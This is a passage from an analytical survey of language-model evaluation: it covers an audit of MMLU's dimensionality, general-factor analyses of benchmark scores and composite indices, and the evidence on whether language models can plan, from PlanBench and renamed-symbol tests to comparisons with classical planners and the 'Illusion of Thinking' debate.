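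The formula gives each test-taker a single ability, θ. Fitting it to MMLU assumes that the exam measures one ability, so the fit can't show that it does. To test the assumption, a researcher has to fit a model that allows for two abilities and see whether they differ.

### An audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain did this with the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 MMLU test items. The models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. They used MMLU's existing division of its subjects into science and mathematics (3,153 items in 19 subjects) and everything else (10,889 items in 38), and estimated two abilities for each model, one per group.

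The two abilities correlated at 0.965, so they shared about 93% of their variation. Paquin and Jain stress that the correlation is reliably below 1, and that assuming two abilities predicted held-out answers better than assuming one. The improvement is statistically clear but tiny. Averaged over roughly 704,000 held-out answers, it raised the probability assigned to the actual result by about 0.035% of its value. For most purposes, a model's result in one group of subjects predicts its result in the other very well.

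They nevertheless conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts rather than reasoning, based partly on an analysis of what makes items difficult. They calculated nine features of each question's text, including the rarity of its words, the density of names, and the longest chain of logical operations. Together, these features explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Software that represented the meaning of the whole item explained 12.7%, but the item's subject alone explained 13.5%. Because the nine features leave more than 96% of the variation unexplained, they can't show whether most items are hard because they require rare facts or because they require reasoning.

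The features predicted difficulty about twice as well in science as elsewhere, but random groups of 19 subjects produced gaps at least that large 8% of the time. Only one of the nine features differed between the two groups under the strictest test. Science questions with more names tended to be harder, while in other subjects names made no difference. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add conditions to a science problem but serve as memory cues elsewhere. That may be right, but a correlation between names and difficulty can't show how a model reaches its answers.

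Their most practical finding concerns rankings. Of the 50 models with the best overall MMLU scores, 11 (22%) were not among the top 50 in science. Someone choosing a model for scientific work might therefore pick the wrong one. But science makes up less than a quarter of the test, and any small part of a test will rank models somewhat differently from the whole. Paquin and Jain checked this with two kinds of control:

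| Part of MMLU compared with the whole | Share of the top 50 displaced |
|---|---|
| Science and mathematics subjects | 22% |
| Random items, same number | 14.4% |
| Random groups of whole subjects | 22.4% |

Random items reproduced about two-thirds of the displacement, and random groups of subjects reproduced all of it, so science is no more of an outlier than other groups of subjects. Paquin and Jain acknowledge this and present the 22% as a practical drawback, not as separate proof of two abilities.

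Paquin and Jain also asked whether stronger models' performance drops more when a science question requires longer reasoning. A simple analysis suggested a strong effect, with a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and how well it handled longer chains of reasoning. But simulated data without the effect gave an even stronger correlation of −0.90. This happens because weak models already score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, so their scores can't fall much further. When they included this floor in their statistical model, a small effect remained.

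The conclusion about retrieval may still be correct, but separating science from other subjects is a poor way to test it. College biology counts as science even though it requires a lot of recall, while formal logic falls in the other group. The better evidence is that models gain far more from writing out their reasoning on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

The audit does identify a minority of models whose total score is misleading. For about 83% of the models, ability in the two groups differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. But Qwen2-72B, from Alibaba, was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in science, which its overall score does not show.

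### A general factor behind the scores

The 0.965 correlation fits an opposing view that most benchmarks largely measure the same thing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, underlies people's results on different mental tests. Researchers look for such shared causes with factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error. The weights are called loadings. If two tests load on one factor at 0.8 and 0.9, and have nothing else in common, their scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

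Kearns describes three earlier attempts to find the factors behind language models' scores, and adds a fourth:

| Researchers | Models | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Variance due to largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | tasks from HELM | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard tasks | 0.73 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | not given | about 80% |
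| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 0.64 | 72% |

The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable because the methods define variance differently, but in all four, much of the variation was shared. Models that do well on one BIG-Bench Hard task usually do well on the others, although the tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and interpreting logical formulas. There is also some discriminant evidence, since two tasks that both involve recalling details from lists correlated at 0.93, while one about sports and one about who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

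Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability". Kearns argues that such a factor mostly reflects model size, because larger models tend to score higher on everything. Kearns found that size explained 47% of the variation in the largest factor. When Kearns added size to the analysis and modelled the relationship between ability and score as an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, the large factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

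Kearns's own figures suggest that size is only part of the explanation. The S-shaped relationship, without any information about size, gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size also predicted new results less accurately than scores on other tasks did. Kearns used the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.47 using components that Ruan and colleagues' method extracted from the other tasks. The components did better on all 19 tasks. Kearns's new method lowered the average error to 1.16, but that further gain could easily be due to chance.

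One likely reason is that models of equal size can differ in the amount and quality of text they trained on. The factor would then reflect the overall scale and quality of training, of which the number of parameters is only one part.

This is a good reply to Raji and colleagues, because it shows that even an arbitrary collection of tasks can predict scores on other tasks. But it doesn't explain what the models have in common, or show that they contain a single mechanism for intelligence. A factor summarises differences within a population, and this population is unusual because many of the models are modified copies of the same original. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models cover only 50 combinations of model family and size. Scores would also rise together if developers tuned their models for several leaderboard tests at once.

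The strength of the factor also depends on including very weak models. Suppose two abilities correlate at r across all models, and an evaluator then looks only at a group whose abilities vary u times as much. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the expected correlation within the group is

ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.965 and u = 0.25, the correlation within the narrower range is 0.68. So a test that predicts another almost perfectly across models of all sizes may only moderately predict which of several leading models is better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have similar scores on GPQA Diamond but very different scores on Terminal-Bench Science.

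### Composite indices

The general factor provides a justification for composite indices, such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combine several benchmarks into one number. Errors that are specific to one test, such as a bad answer key or an awkward format, partly cancel out in an average. If k tests all correlate with one another at r because of a single shared factor, the share of the variance in their average that comes from the factor is

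kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

For one test with r = 0.64, the average correlation in Kearns's data, this is 64%, and for ten such tests it is 95%. An index therefore measures whatever the tests have in common better than any single benchmark does, and it is a sensible first guide for someone who needs a model for many kinds of work.

The choice of tests determines what that common element is. In MMLU, for instance, 78% of the items fall outside science and mathematics because its makers found more questions there. An index of mostly programming tests would favour models that are good at programming. Replacing old tests with harder ones keeps an index useful for comparing new models, but it also changes what the index measures, so equal scores from different versions don't mean the same thing.

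Averaging also hides differences that matter for a particular use. In an equally weighted index of ten tests, a 40-point gain on one test raises the average by 4 points, as does a 4-point gain on every test. A laboratory choosing a model to run its analyses, or an evaluator worried about one dangerous skill, needs the separate scores to tell these cases apart.

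## Planning: Blocks World, PlanBench and renamed symbols

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Unlike "language understanding", it had an exact definition long before researchers tested language models on it. Software can generate any number of new problems and check any proposed solution, so evaluators don't need an answer key. The best-known problems involve rearranging toy blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the small ones in 2023. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the best specialised planning software on a much harder set of problems.

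### States, actions, goals and plans

In a classical planning problem, the solver knows everything relevant about the starting situation, and every action has a fixed result. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, which introduced a widely used planning benchmark for language models, write such a problem as

P = ⟨D, I, G⟩

I is the initial state, a set of facts that are true at the start. G is the goal, a set of facts that must be true at the end. D is the domain, which defines the kinds of facts and the available actions. Each action a has a list of facts it requires, pre(a), a list it makes true, add(a), and a list it makes false, del(a). The solver can take action a in state s only if s contains everything in pre(a). The new state is then

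s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Each action deletes certain facts from the state, adds others and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is valid if the solver can take each action in the state left by the previous one and the final state contains every fact in G.

Blocks World has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, describe it as by far the most common example in planning research since the 1960s, although it has little practical use. It needs five kinds of facts: on(x, y), ontable(x), holding(x), handempty, and clear(x), which means that block x has nothing on top and is not in the hand. There are four actions:

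| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

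### One problem, step by step

Suppose block C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The initial state is on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(C), clear(B) and handempty. Six actions solve it:

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack(C, A) | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 2 | put-down(C) | All three blocks are on the table |
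| 3 | pick-up(B) | The hand holds B |
| 4 | stack(B, C) | B is on C; A is on the table |
| 5 | pick-up(A) | The hand holds A |
| 6 | stack(A, B) | A is on B, and B is on C |

A plan that starts with pick-up(A) fails immediately because clear(A) is not in the initial state. A valid plan needs at least six actions, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

Planning researchers call this problem Sussman's anomaly. It caused trouble for early programs that finished one part of the goal before starting the next. If such a program puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, while C is still on A, A ends up under both other blocks. The six-step plan avoids both problems by taking C off A, then putting B on C, then putting A on B.

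### Why a valid plan is easy and a shortest plan is hard

Putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up solves every solvable Blocks World problem. Gupta and Nau (1992) show in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that this takes at most 2m moves for m blocks, or 4m of the actions above. The time to write out the plan grows linearly with the size of the problem. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux describe programs that planned for ten thousand blocks in a second, using methods guaranteed to take at most twice the minimum number of moves.

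Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. They traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. A can't move to E because D is there, and D can't move to C because A is there. One of them has to go to the table first, which adds a move.

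With a single deadlock, either block will do. In a large problem, one block can belong to several deadlocks, so moving the right blocks to the table saves moves later. The minimum number of moves is

m − q + r

where q is the number of blocks already in their final positions and r is the smallest number of extra moves that breaks every deadlock. Counting m and q is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in finding r. Sussman's anomaly has no deadlock, so its minimum is 3 − 0 + 0, or three moves. Slaney and Thiébaux's program for shortest plans copes with about 150 blocks, far fewer than the ten thousand for which their other programs can find a reasonably short plan.

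Most planning tests for language models accept any valid plan (satisficing planning) rather than requiring the best one by some measure, such as length (optimal planning). Satisficing planning in Blocks World needs almost no search, so large problems are hard mainly because the solver has to track the state accurately over many steps. If a solver gets each step right with probability a and never corrects a mistake, a plan of n steps is valid with probability aⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability is 85% for a 16-step plan but only 13% for a 200-step plan. An even chance of completing 1,000 steps requires 99.93% accuracy per step.

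A model that fails with five blocks therefore has trouble following the rules or tracking the state. Success with hundreds of blocks is evidence of careful execution, but little evidence of skill at search. Other domains require more search. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) points out that classical planning in general is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than those in NP.

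### PDDL and automatic checking

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file lists the kinds of facts and the actions. A separate task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The put-down action looks like this, with a question mark before each variable:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
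  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (clear ?ob) (ontable ?ob)
               (handempty) (not (holding ?ob))))
```

A general planner reads both files and searches for a plan, so the same program can handle blocks, lifts or delivery trucks. Evaluators check the plan by simulating it with a program called VAL, as *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes. VAL tests whether the state meets each action's requirements and whether the final state meets the goal. Guessing scores close to zero, because a random sequence of actions rarely reaches the goal.

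VAL can also report what is wrong with a plan. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues used it to send GPT-4 error messages on 50 Blocks World problems it had failed. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 41 of them within 15 rounds of feedback. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do alone has to leave this feedback out.

### PlanBench's other tasks

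PlanBench covers Blocks World and Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. Its Blocks World set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. The standard prompt explains the rules in English and gives a solved example. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues divided planning into eight tasks, and GPT-4's Blocks World scores on them varied widely:

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4 |
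|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Find any valid plan | 34.3% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Find a cheapest plan | 33.0% |
| Plan verification | Judge a given plan and identify any fault | 58.6% |
| Plan execution | State the result of given actions | 31.8% |
| Replanning | Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |
| Plan generalisation | Apply the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 28.2% |
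| Plan reuse | Solve a problem that needs only the first part of an example plan | 65.3% |
| Goal reformulation | Solve an example problem again with its goal restated | 58.0% to 87.0% |

The plan execution score is the best evidence of why GPT-4 failed. This task requires no search, since the model only has to apply the given actions in order and report the final state. GPT-4 got that right less than a third of the time, so it had trouble tracking the state even when it didn't have to choose actions.

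The high scores at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence of planning, because a model can get them by copying from the example in the prompt. InstructGPT-3, an older model, scored 77.8% when the example's goal conditions appeared in a different order, but only 6.8% on plan generation. In later studies, Valmeekam and colleagues mostly retested new models on the 600 plan-generation problems.

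### Changing the names

PlanBench also contains obfuscated domains, in which unrelated words or random strings replace the meaningful names while the structure stays the same. In Mystery Blocksworld, the misleading version of Blocks World, "pickup" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony", and the fact that a block is on the table becomes "planet". For example, the solver can attack an object only when there is harmony. Every plan for the original problem still works after the same substitution.

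A classical planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so renaming the symbols doesn't affect it. Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were general. Researchers now use renaming to test whether a language model works from the stated rules or from what it has read about picking things up and stacking them. If the model's score falls when only the names change, some of its original score depended on the names.

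Valmeekam and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in their 2023 study. They attributed GPT-4's successes to pattern matching, arguing that reasoning should still work when the names change. A lower score on renamed problems isn't enough to show this, because misleading words may also interfere with reasoning that the model would otherwise do correctly, and familiar names help people follow rules too. A high score on renamed problems is easier to interpret, because everyday knowledge about blocks is of little use there unless the model recognises the original puzzle.

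The effect grows with the number of changed names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the facts in Blocks World problems a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model they tested wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the state didn't allow, but it never declined to answer. Deliberately chosen names can reduce success more than random ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a model to invent confusing names, which cut other models' success by over 70%.

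### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

Early scores on PlanBench were low. GPT-3 solved six of the 600 Blocks World problems (1%), and fine-tuning it on examples from a separate set of 1,000 raised that to 122 (20%). GPT-4 solved 210 (35%) without a worked example. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

The main improvement came in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week of its release. These are scores on the 600 problems without a worked example in the prompt:

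| Model | Original names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Among the models without long reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B scored highest with the original names, but it solved only five of the problems with misleading words. GPT-4 did little better, reaching 10%, when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back into the original ones. A solver that could apply the translation and then plan as before should have found the two versions almost equally hard.

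Renaming also lowered o1-preview's scores a lot, but it still solved hundreds of problems whose wording gave it no help. The difference between its scores on misleading words and random strings is harder to interpret, because the random-string version also used PDDL instead of English. In Logistics, it solved 94% of 200 problems with the original names and 52% with random strings.

Even with the original names, o1-preview did much worse on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocks World problems with six to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps. Errors accumulating over more steps can't explain a fall that steep. Even if all the smaller problems had needed only two steps, the minimum in that set, the model's 97.8% score on them would imply an error rate of about 1.1% per step, and it should still have solved about 64% of 40-step problems. Valmeekam and colleagues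 suspected that OpenAI had capped the model's reasoning tokens, because the number it used levelled off as problems got longer. If so, the cap explains part of the fall.

The researchers also tested whether o1-preview could recognise that a problem has no solution. This matters in computer security, for example, where an analyst may want to show that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a network. VAL only checks plans, so it can't confirm that none exists. The researchers therefore took 100 solvable problems and added a condition to each that made its goal impossible. The model correctly called 27% of them unsolvable. It returned an empty plan for 19% and a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for the other 54%.

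With random strings, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models almost never called a problem impossible, whether or not it was. A benchmark made up only of solvable problems would miss this weakness. Some newer benchmarks include impossible problems. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) makes them one of five categories, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) scores them separately.

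Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 small problems in every version. It took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. The o1-preview model took an average of 40 seconds with the original names and 111 seconds with random strings. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

### A harder test against classical planners

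Planners solve PlanBench's small problems instantly, so these problems were no longer useful for comparing planners with language models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) built a much harder test for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, first published in November 2025 and updated with newer models in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all. PlanBench's Blocks World problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

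Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The opponents were three classical planners: LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings and repeated the test:

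| Solver | Solved of 360, original names | Solved of 360, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5, released four months later in 2025, solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the improvement is probably due to GPT-5's training for reasoning. The better models also declined less when the names changed. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

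Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a lead of about three percentage points. If the two results are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about seven points. The two systems are therefore roughly level, both with the original names and with random strings. That is still remarkable for a model that wasn't built as a planner, because GPT-3.5 could not solve any of these tasks.

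### Where the planners still win

The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Rearrange blocks | 29 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern with several robots | 21 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
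| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 22 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 |

The planners are well ahead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and slightly ahead in Transport with the original names. LAMA solved more than twice as many Rovers tasks as Gemini. The language models do best where a plan repeats a pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Sokoban, by contrast, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so an early mistake can make the goal unreachable.

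Using the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The claim that the model beats the planners therefore holds only when it is compared with each planner individually.

Blocks World also favours the language model in a way the score doesn't show. The general planners receive only the PDDL files and have to find a workable approach through search, while Gemini's reasoning shows that it often used the familiar method of putting every block on the table and then building. A special-purpose program using that method would solve all 45 tasks almost instantly. Gemini's 34 solved tasks are therefore stronger evidence that it can carry out a long plan accurately than that it can solve an unfamiliar problem. Across all the domains, the language models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, the longest of which was GPT-5's 1,729-step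 plan in Miconic.

### Seeing through the disguise

Replacing names with random strings leaves a puzzle's structure intact, so a model that has read about the puzzle may still recognise it. Google lets users see its models' reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check for such recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocks World, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for instance by noticing that an agent was pushing objects around a grid. It never named Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

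When the tasks were disguised, Gemini's results fell by a similar amount whether or not it identified the domain. The number of solved tasks fell from 141 to 134 (5%) in the four domains it didn't identify, and from 104 to 97 (7%) in the four it did. This gives little support to the idea that the model succeeds only when it remembers the puzzle, since it should then have lost far more in the domains it didn't identify. The comparison is imperfect, because the domains differ in other ways and a model may recognise a puzzle without writing its name. The changes in single domains are also partly noise, since each task had only one attempt. In Transport, for example, Gemini solved four more tasks with random strings than with the original names. Gemini is also unlikely to have succeeded by remembering the specific tasks, because Corrêa and colleagues had generated new ones.

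Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536. Hitting that limit may explain some of the remaining losses in performance.

### What the plans cost

The planners ran on a single processor core, often for a few seconds per task. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, over 120 times the planners' memory limit, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy. The planners also return only valid plans, while a language model's output must be checked with VAL before anyone can rely on it. For a company that already has its problem in PDDL, a classical planner is the obvious choice in most of these domains.

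Most real problems aren't written in PDDL, and translating them into it takes expertise. A language model can write the files and leave the search to a planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, described in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, in which the model also uses error messages to repair the PDDL. With GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, the system solved all the Mystery Blocksworld problems they tried.

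### Newer models

La Malfa and colleagues also tested models alone on PlanBench, with 50 problems per domain and three runs:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 99.2% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 96.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 97.0% |
| Logistics with misleading words | 7.3% | 97.5% |

Judging by the Gemini scores, PlanBench's small problems seem close to saturation, even with renamed symbols. GPT-5.4's scores probably understate its ability, perhaps because it answered with little or no reasoning. It averaged about 28% over the four domains, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model, averaged 77% in the same study.

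The grading adds more uncertainty. Instead of using VAL, La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference solution, which may reject valid plans that differ from the reference. When GPT-5-mini graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the Mystery Blocksworld score varied by six points and the Logistics score by ten. This variation is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but large enough to reverse a close ranking.

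GPT-5.4 did better on *PlanningBench* (2026), which checks each plan against a list of requirements. At its highest reasoning setting, it met 92% of the requirements on average but satisfied the whole list on only 63% of the problems, compared with 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So many of GPT-5.4's failed plans were mostly right, though a pass-or-fail checker such as VAL would give them no credit.

GPT-6 Astra still does poorly on some planning puzzles. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about topological relations, such as whether one thing encloses another. Its planning tasks come in several levels of difficulty. People solved nearly all of the easy ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of those and only 18% of the hard ones.

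## What success and failure on planning puzzles show

Within about three years, language models went from failing small Blocks World problems to roughly matching the best specialised planners. Researchers drew sweeping conclusions from the early failures, and in 2025 a team at Apple drew similar ones about reasoning models. Whether those conclusions hold depends on why the models failed. A model may fail to find a plan, make a mistake while writing out a plan it has found, or track the positions of the pieces incorrectly.

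### The argument that language models can't plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against language models as planners. It comes from the Arizona State University group that developed PlanBench.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model can't be working out the answers to logical questions, because it spends a fixed amount of time on each token, however hard the question. Some logical questions need far more work than others, and for some no procedure is sure to finish. The argument is right about a single token, but reasoning models get around the limit by writing more tokens on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that step-by-step text changes the prompt. That objection is weak when the model writes the text itself.

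They also cited test results. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and renaming the actions and objects lowered its scores further, so they inferred that models retrieve half-remembered plans instead of making new ones. Later models no longer perform this poorly. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched a competition-winning planner and solved only 6% fewer tasks after renaming.

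Another premise was that models can't check plans either. Kambhampati and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it passed over correct colourings it had already found. Kambhampati's group concluded that a model can't improve by criticising its own plans, or by training on plans that only it has checked. Later evidence on this is indirect. Reasoning models go back over their work and plan far better than GPT-4 did, but we can't tell from a correct final plan whether the checking produced it.

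Finally, they explained why other researchers had reported success. A model can list sensible steps for a wedding, and a reader may mistake the list for a plan when nobody has checked whether two steps need the same person at the same time. This warning still applies to plans that people judge by eye, but not to the recent results, which Corrêa and colleagues checked with VAL.

The argument is still entirely right that a language model can return an invalid plan or fail to find a plan that exists, as Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user without a checker would have needed another way to find out which ones.

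### LLM-Modulo: a model that proposes and software that checks

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a way to keep using language models in planning, a loop called LLM-Modulo in which the model suggests a plan and a set of critics tests it. Some critics check correctness, using VAL or a simulator, and others assess matters of taste, such as whether a trip has enough variety. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again until the plan passes every correctness critic or the attempts run out. The model can also help experts write the formal description of the domain and help users add detail to a vague request. People stay out of the inner loop, partly because someone who keeps prompting a model until it is right may be supplying the answer.

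In an early version of this loop, VAL's error messages helped GPT-4 solve most of the Blocks World problems it had failed. The same method reached 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in Blocks World with misleading names. The 10% result shows the limit of the design, since critics can reject bad plans but the loop returns nothing if the model never proposes a good one. On a travel-planning test, critics raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score about sixfold from the 0.7% it had reached with the best prompting methods, so it still failed most of the time.

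### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, after reasoning models had made much of the older evidence obsolete, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that these models had limits of their own. The Apple team used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, using a third, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
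| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks | Grows roughly in line with n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most had a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

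On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero for both kinds of model. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight.

The models also wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less as they neared the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini. Giving the models an algorithm for the puzzle made almost no difference to their performance. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

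### Impossible crossings and unfinished lists

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits Claude Opus with mostly writing. His clearest objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple team had counted failures on such instances against the models. The team accepted the correction and now reports only smaller instances. They point out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, a version that can be solved.

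*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model reliably solved instances with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, always returning together. This keeps every actor with their agent and takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With room for three, pairs have to split up, and the solver has to search for a safe order. Success with 100 pairs therefore shows that the model can repeat a simple pattern for a long time, but is weak evidence that it can search.

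Lawsen's second objection was that long answers run into output limits. But at about ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and one for 12 disks only about 41,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

Shojaee and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that models fail because of limits on output length. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023, and with eight disks around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the objection directly, by asking for a few moves at a time and restarting from the position reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around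 eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth.

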